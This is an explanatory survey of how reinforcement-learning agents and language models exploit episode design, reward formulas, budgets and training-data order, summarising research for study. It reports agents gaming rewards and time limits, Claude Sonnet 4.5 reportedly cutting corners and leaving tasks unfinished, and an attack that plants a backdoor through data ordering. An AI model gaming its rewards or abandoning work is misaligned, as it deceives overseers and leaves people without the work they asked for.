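In reinforcement learning, a software agent's actions affect what happens next and often when the episode ends, whereas a test taker who predicts the next answer by counting earlier ones cannot change it. After each step the agent receives a number called the *reward*, and training adjusts the agent to increase its *return*, the sum of the rewards over an episode. Most methods *discount* later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward loses 1% of its weight for each step of delay. An episode *terminates* when the agent reaches a goal, fails or runs out of time, and the agent receives no reward after that. Designers decide where an episode starts, what ends it and how long it may last, and agents can exploit all three choices.

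### The same game every time

The Arcade Learning Environment, a standard test of reinforcement learning, lets agents play dozens of games written for the Atari 2600 console. The console had no source of randomness, so in almost every game the same joystick moves always lead to the same result. An agent can therefore do well by memorizing moves, without reacting to the screen.

*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) describes a program called the Brute that does this deliberately. It stores the sequences of moves it has tried and the points they earned. Because the game never varies, one try shows exactly how many points a sequence earns. The Brute then follows the best sequence it has found, with an occasional random move to search for a better one. In an earlier comparison under different rules, it beat the best learning method of the time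 on 45 of 55 games.

To address this, the researchers introduced *sticky actions*. At every frame, the game has a 25% chance of repeating the previous action instead of the agent's new one. This delays a new action by a third of a frame on average, which matters little to an agent that responds to the screen. But a memorized sequence with 20 changes of action has only a 0.3% chance of running exactly as planned.

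The table shows average scores over the last 100 games of training, after 50 million frames. DQN is a neural network that learns from screen images, and Sarsa(λ) is a simpler method that uses hand-designed features.

| Game | Brute, fixed | Brute, sticky | Sarsa(λ), fixed | Sarsa(λ), sticky | DQN, fixed | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 4,173 | 3,411 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
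| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 2,098 | 1,851 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.1 | 31.8 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,340 | 1,204 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 723 | 583 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute had the highest scores in Asterix and Space Invaders until sticky actions cut them by 96% and 90%. DQN's scores changed by at most 11%. The paper concludes that sticky actions substantially affected only the Brute, but Sarsa(λ)'s scores also fell by 18% and 19% in those two games. Sarsa(λ) may have relied slightly on the games unfolding the same way each time, or the delays caused by sticky actions may have made the games harder.

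Random starts are a weaker remedy than sticky actions. Some researchers began each evaluation with a random number of idle steps, and others started from positions taken from a person's game. Everything after the start remains deterministic, and Machado and colleagues note that methods like the Brute still perform well. With up to 30 idle steps there are only 31 possible starts, and a program can memorize a sequence of actions for each. The Brute also stores the screen images it encounters, which it doesn't need when every game starts identically but could use to pick the right sequence when starts vary. In Freeway, idle steps have no effect. Sticky actions add randomness throughout the game, which protects against memorization unless an agent recovers the random seed.

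Replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones also makes memorization ineffective, but in the game Q\*bert a single wrong move can send the character off the pyramid. With sticky actions, the agent can cancel such a move before it becomes fatal.

Developers can test whether an environment is deterministic by replaying the same actions several times. Researchers ran this test ten times from one saved position in *DSLE* (2026), a learning environment based on boss fights in the video game Dark Souls. The runs first diverged at step 12 and ended after 134 to 200 steps. An agent could therefore memorize the opening of that fight but would have to react to the rest.

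### Time limits that look like failure

Many agents learn to estimate the *value* of a state, which is the discounted return they can expect from that state onward. They usually update an estimate without waiting for the episode to finish, using the reward they just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. This method is called *bootstrapping*. If the episode has terminated, no further rewards can follow, so they use only the last reward.

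Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for every step it stays upright, with a discount factor of 0.99. If it can continue indefinitely, its value is

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100

Now suppose the training program stops every episode after 300 steps and reports the stop as a termination. Ten steps before the stop, the value is only

(1 − 0.99¹⁰) / (1 − 0.99) ≈ 9.6

The robot may be standing in exactly the same way in both cases. A learner that cannot observe the elapsed time gets conflicting information about the same posture and learns an average value. If every step looks alike, that average V satisfies V = 1 + 0.99 × (299/300) × V, so V is about 75. This is too low for a robot that can continue and much too high for one about to stop.

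Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, propose different solutions for two situations. If the time limit is part of the task, the agent should see how much time remains. In their simplest example, the agent can wait, which earns nothing, or jump, which earns one point but loses one point on every remaining step. The best strategy is to jump on the last step, which an agent without a clock cannot identify. In episodes of three or more steps, such an agent does best by never jumping.

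If the time limit exists only to give the agent varied experience, the learner should bootstrap at the cut-off by adding the estimated value of the next state, as if the episode were continuing. A failure, such as a fall, still counts as a termination, so the training program has to report the two kinds of ending separately.

In a small grid world, an agent's behavior depended on how its training handled the time limit. Reaching one corner earned 50 points, reaching another earned 20, each move lost a point, and episodes lasted three steps. An agent trained in the standard way always headed for the nearest goal, even when it could not get there in time. An agent that could also see the remaining time stayed put when both goals were too far away. A third agent was trained with bootstrapping past the cut-off, which counts the estimated rewards that would have followed if the episode had continued.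 It headed for the 50 points, which is the best strategy when time is unlimited.

The researchers also trained Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns rewards for moving forward. When episodes lasted 300 steps and the robot could see how much time remained, it learned to throw itself forward just before the end, gaining extra distance from a leap that would have ended in a fall if the episode had continued. This is the right strategy for a 300-step race, but a designer who wants a robot that can hop would consider it an exploit. In another experiment, a learner that bootstrapped past the cut-off trained on episodes of only 200 steps and then hopped for at least a million steps, about two hours of simulated time.

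Randomizing episode length would solve only half of this problem. If every step had a 1 in 300 chance of being the last, the robot could not time a final leap. But a learner that treated these stops as terminations would still estimate the value of standing as 75 instead of 100. Correcting the estimate requires the learner to treat artificial stops differently from real terminations, even when the stops are unpredictable.

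Bootstrapping may give a poor estimate at the cut-off if the agent has seldom experienced what comes next. Pardo and colleagues recommend starting episodes from sufficiently varied states. Random starts help here by broadening the agent's experience, although they did little to prevent memorization in Atari games.

### Rewards that favour staying or leaving

In imitation learning, an agent learns from recordings of an expert instead of from a reward set by the designer. One method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), trains a classifier called the *discriminator* to distinguish the expert's actions from the agent's. The discriminator estimates the probability D that each action came from the expert, and the agent earns more reward for actions with a higher D.

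*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) shows that two common formulas for this reward unintentionally affect how long episodes last. The first, −log(1 − D), is never negative, so the agent gains by prolonging the episode. The second, log D, is never positive, so the agent gains by ending it. The bias arises because the software assigns zero reward to everything after termination, whether or not the expert would have wanted the episode to end.

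Their example has two rooms and a goal. The expert walks from room 1 to room 2 and then to the goal. A second agent returns to room 1 once before finishing, so it makes four moves instead of two. The ideal discriminator bases D on how often each of them makes a move:

| Move | Share of expert's moves | Share of agent's moves | D | Reward, −log(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room 1 to room 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.69 |
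| Room 2 back to room 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Room 2 to goal | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2/3 | 1.10 |

With a discount factor of 0.99, the expert's route yields 0.69 + 0.99 × 1.10 = 1.78. The detour yields 0.69 + 0 + 0.99² × 0.69 + 0.99³ × 1.10 = 2.44, or 37% more. The discriminator correctly gives no reward for walking back, but it rewards the agent again for returning to room 2.

This bias can also make a method look better than it is. Kostrikov and colleagues trained an agent on Hopper with a discriminator that always gave D = 0.5, so the reward was the same at every step and contained no information about the expert. Yet the agent scored about 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's score, and outperformed behavioural cloning, which trains an agent directly on the expert's actions. Hopper's episodes end when the robot falls, so a constant positive reward is enough to teach it to stay up. The experiment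 serves as a partial-input baseline for imitation learning and suggests that part of a GAIL agent's score on such tasks may not come from imitation.

In the experiments for *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020), agents with positive rewards always ran to the time limit and failed to learn the task. Negative rewards instead encourage agents to end episodes early. They worked well when completing the task was the only way to end an episode. When there were other ways, they produced shorter episodes but fewer successes than the neutral rewards the paper proposes.

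A bias towards ending episodes early helps on some tasks and hurts on others, so testers should use both kinds. *DERAIL* (2020) provides a simple pair. In both tasks, the agent can keep moving between two states until time runs out or end the episode early. Each step earns 1 point in the first task and loses 1 point in the second, so an algorithm with this bias does badly on the first and well on the second.

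Kostrikov and colleagues correct the bias by learning a reward for what happens after the end. They treat a finished episode as if the agent had entered an *absorbing state*, which it can never leave. They add a marker for this state to the data and let the discriminator compare how often the expert and the agent are in it. If the expert finishes quickly and the agent wanders, the absorbing state is more typical of the expert, and reaching it earns a higher reward. If the expert stays up while the agent keeps falling, the absorbing state is typical of the agent and earns little. The return from the last step becomes

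reward for the last step + 0.99 / (1 − 0.99) × reward per step in the absorbing state

The second term is 99 times the reward per step, so a small learned reward can outweigh what the agent would gain by delaying. The researchers found this formula less stable than adding absorbing-state steps to the training data. They tested the correction on a simulated robot arm that had to reach or push blocks. With the positive reward and no correction, the arm failed completely even after training on 600 human demonstrations, while the corrected method learned quickly.

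Another solution is to hide the ending from the agent. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) aimed to train agents only on people's judgments, but the rules for ending an episode also revealed information about the task. The researchers replaced these endings with penalties that the agent had to learn. In Atari games, they also stopped telling the agent when it had lost a life or when a game had ended. This suits an experiment on feedback, where any other source of information would confuse the result, but it is less suitable for a robot that has to stop after a fall.

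### Cheaper mistakes in longer answers

Language models also learn from episodes of varying length. A common training method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), has a model write several answers to the same question and compares their rewards. An answer's *advantage* is the difference between its reward and the group's average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes the tokens (pieces of text) in answers with a positive advantage more likely and those in answers with a negative advantage less likely.

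Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, point out that GRPO also divides each answer's contribution by its length. Suppose two of four answers are right, with a reward of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones. The advantages are then +1 and −1, and each token gets the following weight:

| Answer | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Right | +0.01 | +0.001 |
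| Wrong | −0.01 | −0.001 |

Training discourages each token in the long wrong answer only a tenth as strongly as in the short one. It therefore favours long answers among the wrong ones and short answers among the right ones. As a result, training does less to discourage rambling when the model cannot solve a problem, though it still doesn't favour wrong answers over right ones.

The fix, Dr. GRPO, divides by a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens, instead of the answer's length. It also stops dividing by the standard deviation, because that division gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions. With a constant of 1,000, every token in the example gets a weight of +0.0005 or −0.0005, however long its answer is. Liu and colleagues found the same length bias in five popular open-source implementations of PPO, an older training method, although PPO's formula doesn't contain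 the bias. They suspect that programmers carried over the division by length from pretraining, where it does no harm because the texts have a fixed length.

The best-known example of growing answers is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning without prior examples of reasoning. Many people took its increasingly long answers as a sign that it was learning to reason. Liu and colleagues measured the average length of its answers to 500 mathematics questions and compared them with those of the model it was trained from:

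| Answers | Before training | After training | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 621 characters | 4,965 characters | 8.0 times |
| Incorrect | 1,039 characters | 8,206 characters | 7.9 times |

These figures don't show that the bias caused the growth. Incorrect answers were about 1.7 times as long as correct ones both before and after training, but the bias should have widened that gap. The researchers suggest that incorrect answers are longer because they more often come from hard questions. The figures also leave out answers that hit the length limit.

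Their direct comparison is better evidence. They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights using each method. Under GRPO, the model's answers kept getting longer even after its rewards had begun to level off. Under Dr. GRPO, they stopped growing much sooner. Incorrect answers on benchmarks were also substantially shorter, and accuracy was similar.

Later measurements mostly agree. In *R²PO* (2026), 100 steps of GRPO left correct answers at 212 tokens on average but lengthened incorrect ones from 281 to 295. This 5% increase could be chance, since it is small and was measured on only 100 questions. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found a large gap in length between incorrect and correct answers when it trained a small Qwen3 model with GRPO. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that a simpler training method also produced longer answers when it used both correct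 and incorrect answers than when it used only correct ones.

*Cliff* (2026) argues, on the contrary, that GRPO lengthens answers only if correct answers are already longer than incorrect ones, so a model gains nothing from padding. The argument adds up the advantages of all tokens in a group, giving each token the full advantage of its answer, as the repaired method does. The original formula first divides each answer's advantage by its length, which makes the sum always zero, so the argument no longer predicts anything about length. It is therefore a good reason to expect the repair to work, but a weak defence of the original formula.

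The size of the bias also depends on how often the model is right. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) says that the effects of right and wrong answers roughly cancel out in GRPO. In a related method, GSPO, right answers have the larger effect, and the same division makes answers shorter and shorter. Even so, dividing by a constant seems the better default, since it takes a one-line change and removes the bias in both directions. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, recommends Dr. GRPO when answers keep getting longer without becoming more accurate.

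### Cut-offs and budgets for language models

Language models have time limits too, because developers cap the length of an answer. If a model reaches the cap before finishing, the training program can count the answer as wrong or ignore it. Counting it as wrong repeats the mistake made with the upright robot, since the model might have been about to succeed.

The better choice depends on the cap. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) reports that leaving out unfinished answers helped when the cap was short. The benefit shrank at 16,000 tokens and almost disappeared at 24,000, and at 32,000 the model did better if unfinished answers counted as wrong. This makes sense if a short cap cuts off many good answers, while a long one mostly cuts off answers that were unlikely to succeed. *Part I* (2025), a study of reinforcement-learning techniques for language models, also found that leaving out unfinished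 answers helped substantially at 8,000 tokens. At 20,000, it led the model to write longer answers.

For an agent that works on a task over many turns, the limit may instead apply to turns, tool calls or the total amount of text. Pardo and colleagues' advice suggests telling the agent how much remains, but this can backfire. According to Fortune (2025), the AI company Cognition found that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 cut corners or left tasks unfinished as if it were running out of space, even when plenty remained. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes the same behavior, sometimes called "context anxiety". Anthropic reports that summarizing earlier parts of the conversation did not fix it well enough, so the company had a fresh agent take over with notes on the work so far.

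Agents also tend to underestimate how much they will need to spend. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 Instant, working in four environments, then showed each model its own unfinished runs and asked how much more it would have to spend. In every environment, every model underestimated the amount more often than it overestimated it. In runs that eventually failed, the models still usually predicted success after using 60% of the budget. Stopping whenever a model declared the task impossible saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs but lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

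Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, tested whether training can teach agents to adapt to a budget when they are told the total and remaining amounts at every turn. On AppWorld, a set of tasks that agents complete by writing code, untrained Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion weights completed only 19% and 37% of the tasks within 36 turns. Training that rewarded success regardless of how much the agents used helped somewhat, but they still often exceeded the budget. They learned to adapt to it much better when exceeding it also reduced their reward.

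The researchers compared several ways of enforcing the limit. They used Dr. GRPO throughout so that failed runs would not grow longer for the reason described above. The table shows how far, on average, three of these methods fell short of the best method at each budget.

| What happens at the limit during training | Average shortfall in tasks completed within budget |
|---|---|
| The run stops | 7.6 percentage points |
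| The run continues but earns nothing | 3.3 percentage points |
| The run continues but earns −1 | 6.0 percentage points |

Letting a run continue past its budget takes more compute, but it exposes the agent to overspending, which training can then discourage. Agents generally kept to the budget best under the −1 penalty. The penalty probably also made them too cautious near the limit, since a failure within budget scored better than a success just over it. Each comparison used only one seed, so small differences between methods may be due to chance.

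The agents also adapted to the unit of the budget. When the budget was set in turns, the prompt encouraged them to combine several tool calls in one turn. Agents trained with three of the budget-based rewards made about 1.9 calls per turn with a budget of 10 turns and about 1.5 or 1.6 with a budget of 32, while the agent trained only for success made about one. Combining calls is sensible if each turn takes money or time. If the expense comes from the calls instead, the designer should limit calls, because an agent can stay within a turn budget without making fewer calls.

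## What models learn from the order of their training data

In the cases so far, the arrangement of a task gave a learner information about what would earn a reward. The order of training examples can shape a model even when that order predicts nothing, because each example changes the model slightly before the next one arrives. A random order is still one particular order, and some of that order has a lasting effect on the model.

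### Why A then B differs from B then A

A neural network usually trains on small groups of examples called *batches*. For each batch, the training program calculates the *loss*, which measures how wrong the model's predictions are, and the *gradient*, which measures how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly. It then moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The *learning rate*, η, sets the size of the step.

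Suppose a model trains on batch A and then on batch B. Write g_A and g_B for the two gradients at the starting weights. The first step moves the weights by −η g_A, so the program calculates B's gradient at a new point, where it is approximately

g_B − η H_B g_A

H_B is the *Hessian* of B's loss, a table of how quickly B's gradient changes as each weight moves. The second term exists only because A came first. If B comes first, the matching term is −η H_A g_B, and the two orders leave the weights apart by about

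η² × (H_B g_A − H_A g_B)

The order of batches affects even a model with a single weight w, starting at 0. Suppose batch A's loss is ½(w − 1)², which is lowest at 1, and batch B's is ½(w + 1)², which is lowest at −1. With a learning rate of 0.1, A moves the weight to 0.1. B's gradient is 1.1 there, compared with 1 at the starting point, so B moves the weight back by 0.11, to −0.01. In the opposite order, the weight ends at 0.01. The weight ends slightly closer to the minimum of whichever batch came last, and a learning rate ten times smaller makes the gap between the two results a hundred times smaller.

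*Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?* (2026) reports that the measured gap matched this formula to within 1% for learning rates up to 0.01. However, the formula covers only one small step on each batch, and a training run has many thousands of steps. The effect of order over a whole run depends on whether the order-dependent terms add up or cancel. If the batches come in the same order in every *epoch* (pass through the data), the terms point in similar directions, and their total can grow in proportion to the number of steps. If the developer reshuffles every epoch, the terms point in unrelated directions, and their total grows only with the square root of the number of steps. After 10,000 steps, the total could be 10,000 times the size of a single term with a fixed order, but only about 100 times with reshuffling. Reshuffling still leaves an average effect, but it is the same for every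 order.

Most language models are trained with an optimizer that has a memory, which makes order matter more. AdamW, a common choice, updates the weights using a running average of recent gradients, so each gradient takes effect over many steps. *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise* (Sweeney, 2026) shows that with such an optimizer, a learning rate ten times smaller shrinks the gap between models trained on the same data in different orders only about tenfold. After 16 steps with typical settings, the first gradient has had about 82% of its effect and the last only 10%.

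The order of training data can decide the result of an experiment. Sweeney fine-tuned a small Llama model on two mixtures of mathematics and code, with 25 different shuffles of each. Comparing a single run of each mixture would have contradicted the average result 16.5% of the time at the lowest of three learning rates and 43.7% of the time at the highest. The two mixtures were almost equally good, so choosing the worse one would have mattered little, but any comparison this close needs several shuffles rather than one fixed seed, which makes the result repeatable but no more reliable.

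### One shuffle, used again and again

LeDoux (2026), in *The Order Is The Message*, tested what happens when the order stays the same. The task was to add two numbers and keep the remainder after division by 9973 (addition modulo 9973). Four copies of a small transformer started with identical weights and trained on the same 300,000 of the roughly 99 million possible pairs. They saw each pair once per epoch, in different orders. LeDoux tested them on a million other pairs and stopped training at 99.5% test accuracy or after 5,000 epochs.

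| Order of the training pairs | Same order every epoch? | Test accuracy | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted by the first number's remainder after division by 99 | Yes | 99.5% | 487 |
| One random shuffle, reused | Yes | 99.5% | 659 |
| A new random shuffle each epoch | No | 0.30% | 5,000 |
| Sorted by the correct answer | Yes | 0.01% | 5,000 |

Guessing would give 0.01% accuracy. The model trained with fresh shuffles memorized its training pairs but did not learn to add. Sorting the pairs by the correct answer prevented even memorization, probably because each batch covered only eight or nine neighbouring answers and the next batch covered different ones.

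Shuffling the data once is different from reshuffling it every epoch. LeDoux drew the order at random but reused it, so from the second epoch on it was a fixed pattern, and its effects could accumulate like those of a deliberately chosen order.

The first model also contained information that no single training pair could have supplied. Networks that solve this kind of problem tend to represent numbers as points on circles, since the sums wrap around like the hours on a clock. In this model, the numbers from 0 to 9972 went around the most prominent circle 101 times, or about once every 99 numbers, which was the spacing LeDoux had used to sort the pairs. The pattern appeared by the third epoch with all six seeds, although each seed selected different training pairs. Five of the six models reached high accuracy within 700 epochs, while the sixth stalled at 20% to 25%. With a reused random shuffle,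 all six succeeded.

The comparison is limited because LeDoux ran the fresh shuffles with only one seed and relied on earlier studies for the claim that they usually fail with so little data. A fixed order also keeps the same 256 pairs together in every batch, so the experiment can't separate the effect of grouping from the effect of sequence. LeDoux calculated that order accounts for 83% to 89% of each epoch's gradient, depending on the strategy. That figure includes noise and is slightly higher for fresh shuffles than for the two orders that worked, so it is weak evidence about what a model learns from order.

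The advantage shrinks when there is enough training data. With a modulus of 97 and about a quarter of all pairs used for training, fresh shuffles also worked. Averaged over five seeds, the fixed orders took 9% fewer epochs under the setting that discouraged large weights most strongly, and reusing a random shuffle took 32% fewer epochs under the setting that discouraged them least.

Modular addition also suits the effect unusually well. LeDoux argues that almost any fixed order of numbers on a circle contains some repeating pattern that helps with addition. There is no reason to expect the same of most tasks. The effect also takes many epochs to build up, and large language models usually train on most documents only once. The result is good evidence that reusing a shuffle can steer training, but weak evidence that it would help a language model.

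### Documents that return in a cycle

Language models respond to a repeated order when researchers train them on one. In *Reawakening knowledge*, Yang, Jones and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned openly available language models called Pythia on news articles that always came in the same order. In the main experiment, a model with 1 billion weights went through a sequence of 100 articles five times, taking ten training steps on each article every time. No training text contained more than one article.

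Networks usually forget an article as they train on others. During the second epoch, the loss on the first article rose until around the sixtieth article, then fell. By the time the first article returned, the model had recovered more than half of what it had forgotten. When the researchers instead reshuffled the other articles every epoch, the loss kept rising until the first article came back.

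They also measured the loss on each article just before the model trained on it again. The table gives average losses for the second to fifth epochs, and lower losses are better.

| Model size (weights) | Fixed cycle | New shuffle each epoch |
|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 1.09 | 1.34 |
| 1 billion | 1.03 | 1.51 |
| 1.4 billion | 1.14 | 1.51 |
| 2.8 billion | 1.34 | 1.79 |

The cycle lowered the loss by 19% to 32%. Recovery generally increased with model size, and a model with 160 million weights recovered far less than the larger ones. Recovery also occurred in models that started from random weights, though more weakly, and in some image models.

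Yang and colleagues call this "anticipatory recovery". It more likely happens because the model comes to represent neighbouring articles in similar ways than because it predicts which article comes next, since training on an article helped the one before it in the cycle nearly as much as the one after it. Near the end of an epoch, the model trains on the articles that precede the first one in the cycle, and the first one benefits as their neighbour. The path of the weights fits this explanation, as it formed a spiral with one full turn per epoch in a simplified three-dimensional view.

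The recovery weakened but did not disappear when the researchers hid up to 30% of the words in one test and shifted the excerpt in another. It depended more on how thoroughly the model learned each article. With one training step per article instead of ten, the recovery was slight and required a higher learning rate. It should therefore be small in ordinary pretraining, which uses one step per document and little repetition.

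The lower loss is a benefit for a system that actually meets its tasks in a cycle, but as a measure of what the model remembers, it is misleading in the same way as the score of the networks that alternated between eating and ignoring. The model was tested just after the cycle had prepared it for the tests, and a test halfway through the cycle would have found much more forgetting.

### Traces of when a model learned something

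A model can also retain information about when it learned something. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) used questions and answers about 16,000 famous people, whose names they replaced with random strings so the model could not recognize them. They divided the people into six groups and fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on one group after another, for five epochs each. The groups were otherwise alike, so a question's content did not indicate its group.

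The researchers then asked the model about each person using new wording and recorded its *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing text. The average activations of the six groups lay along a straight line, in the order of training. A *linear probe*, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of activations, distinguished people in the first group from people in the last with more than 90% accuracy, where chance is 50%. The people used to test the probe were not used to train it. The probe was less accurate on groups that had been closer together in the model's training.

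Shuffling the data afterwards did not erase the trace. The researchers trained the model for another 30 epochs on all six groups shuffled together, and new probes could still separate the first group from the last with about 63% accuracy. Probes scored 50% when the groups were shuffled from the start, so shuffling is much more effective when done from the beginning of training.

It is less clear what exactly the activations record. Training the model again on an earlier group moved that group to the "most recent" end of the line, which suggests that the line tracks the latest exposure. But extra epochs also pushed a group in that direction, and 30 epochs of equal exposure should have erased a pure record of recency. Differences in the size of the activations or in the model's confidence explained only a little of the probes' success. The trace was also much stronger for people than for individual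 questions. Probes were right only about 60% of the time about when the model had seen a particular question, and that signal disappeared after mixed training.

A probe can find information that the model never uses. To see whether a model could use it, Krasheninnikov and colleagues took a model trained in two stages and fine-tuned it to say which stage a name came from. It was right 79.8% of the time about names left out of the fine-tuning. They did not find that models use the information without such training, and they worked only with fine-tuned models of up to 8 billion weights. If larger models do use it, they might recognize facts their developers inserted late and treat them differently.

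Models remember texts from late in training better than earlier ones, so even a single random shuffle of the pretraining data leaves a detectable trace. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) uses this to show that one model derives from another. The researchers tested whether more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models gave higher probabilities to texts that their original models had seen later. In all but six cases, the correlation was strong enough that the odds of it arising by chance were about 1 in 100 million or less. The method works because the original order was random, so an unrelated model would favour the later texts only by chance. A similar test can detect a memorized benchmark by checking whether a model gives the published order of the questions a higher probability than other orders.

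### Harm from reordering alone

If the order of training data can steer a model, someone who controls that order can do damage without changing the data. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2021) considers an attacker who has compromised the software that delivers data to the training program. The attacker watches the first epoch and uses it to train a smaller model that estimates the loss on each item. From then on, the attacker orders the items by estimated loss, for example from low to high.

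On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the target network normally reached 90.5% accuracy. Changing the order of the batches, but not their contents, lowered this to between 78% and 80%. When the attacker regrouped the photographs into new batches, the best accuracy was between 26% and 31%. The network reached it in the first epoch, while the attacker was still only watching, and in nearly all later epochs it did about as well as guessing. On a set of news articles, reordering whole batches changed accuracy by less than one point, and regrouping lowered it by 2 to 34 points, depending on the pattern.

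The researchers also planted a *backdoor*, a hidden trigger that makes a model give the attacker's chosen answer. They searched for genuine images whose combined gradient resembled that of doctored images, and showed them to the network together. The trigger then worked 91% of the time on average if the attacker could inspect the network and 68% if not, compared with 99% when the attacker used doctored images directly.

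An auditor who inspected the training examples one by one would find nothing wrong, since every image is genuine and correctly labeled. Counting the examples wouldn't reveal the reordering and regrouping attacks either, because each example still appears once per epoch. The auditor needs a record of the sequence the model received to catch such an attack. If the developer also keeps the seed of each shuffle, the auditor can recompute the intended order and compare the two.

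LeDoux worries that the order of training data could steer a model even without an attacker. Developers increasingly use one model to prepare training data for another, and may reward the first for how well the second learns. That reward could favour orders that steer the second model strongly, even if nobody intended it. LeDoux did not test this, but the proposed precaution takes little effort. A separate process, outside the first model's control, should shuffle the data.

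### Fixed curricula

Developers also choose orders openly. A fixed *curriculum* arranges the training data in advance, often from easy to hard or from low quality to high. Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues, in *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025), trained more than 200 language models on up to 100 billion tokens, using six measures of difficulty and several kinds of schedule. The researchers also tested whether a curriculum helps only because the model scores best before it reaches the hardest and messiest texts. They took three curricula that peaked early and retrained the model, in random order, on the data each had used up to its peak. The shuffled versions beat training on a random sample of all the data, so some of the gain came from leaving texts out. The ordered versions did better still, but the test somewhat favours them because the researchers chose each cut-off at the point where the ordered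 run scored best.

Earlier studies had often found little benefit from sorting, and the learning rate may explain why. Developers usually lower it towards the end of training so that the weights settle. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining* that a curriculum that saves the best texts for last presents them when the model can learn least from them. In their standard schedule, the final learning rate was 1/300 of the peak. They trained models with 1.5 billion weights on 30 billion tokens sorted by quality. With a constant learning rate, the sorted data clearly beat shuffled data, but the advantage shrank as the decay became steeper.

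The proposed remedy was to lower the learning rate only moderately and average the weights from the last part of training, which also reduces noise. Combined with sorted data, this raised the average benchmark score by 1.64% over shuffled data with the usual decay. Sorting alone accounts for only part of this modest gain.

*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) confirmed in more than 250 runs that the better order depends on the learning-rate schedule. Its models trained on general web text and a fixed amount of mathematical text. When the learning rate fell throughout training, mixing in the mathematics earlier gave a lower final loss on mathematics than saving it all for the end, but the reverse was true when the rate stayed constant. The best results came from keeping the rate high after introducing the mathematics and lowering it only in the last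 10% to 40% of the training that remained. Comparing two orders under one learning-rate schedule therefore can't show which is better in general.

The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes the same interaction in a smaller test. Adding more curated text in the final 10% of training gave the best score when the learning rate stayed constant until that point and then dropped quickly. When the rate fell gradually throughout training, the same text slightly lowered the score. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) tests a finished model on data from each part of its training and recommends putting the best texts where the loss is lowest, which can be well before the end of training.

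Sorting can also introduce patterns that the developer didn't intend. In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) sorted the same texts by three linguistic measures, including how common the words are and how early in life people learn them. The texts came from The Pile, which combines many sources, and sorting by word frequency also sorted the sources, putting more computer code early, more medical abstracts near the middle, and more general web pages late. This order presents subjects to the model in blocks, much as the EEG experiment showed people one class at a time, so any benefit could come from the order of subjects instead of the order of difficulty.

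Elgaar and Amiri trained models of up to 410 million weights on 300 billion tokens in each order, and one with 1 billion weights in two of the orders. The models went through the same broad phases of learning in every order. In the smallest models, sorting the data made the gradients less noisy, and reversing one of the curricula lost much of its gain in accuracy. The differences in stability were smaller at 410 million weights. This is some reason to doubt that such curricula would do much for the far larger models now in use, although Luo and colleagues found a benefit at 1.5 billion weights.

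In *What Makes a Good Curriculum?*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models with 4 to 8 billion weights on mathematical reasoning and found that no order was always best. Whether easy-to-hard or hard-to-easy worked better depended on the model's ability and the complexity of the task. Fresh random order thus remains a sensible default for a developer who lacks the resources to tune the order and the learning rate together. A fixed curriculum also keeps to its timetable whether or not the model has mastered the easy material. Adaptive schedules try to overcome this limitation by responding to the model's progress.

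## Difficulty schedules that respond to the learner

An adaptive schedule chooses each item according to how the learner answered earlier ones. The learner can exploit this in two ways. The difficulty of the next item is a clue to whether the last answer was right, because the schedule tends to get easier after mistakes. The learner can also influence which items it gets, for example by deliberately making mistakes to get easier ones. Researchers first studied both methods in tests for people.

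### How an adaptive test chooses a question

A computerized adaptive test estimates the candidate's ability after every answer and picks the next question to suit. Examples include the US licensing exam for nurses and the GMAT, a business-school admission test, as Wang, Fellouris and Chang note in *Sequential Design for Computerized Adaptive Testing that Allows for Response Revision* (2015). The usual theory puts the candidate's ability θ and the question's difficulty b on the same scale. In one common version, the chance of a right answer is

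p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

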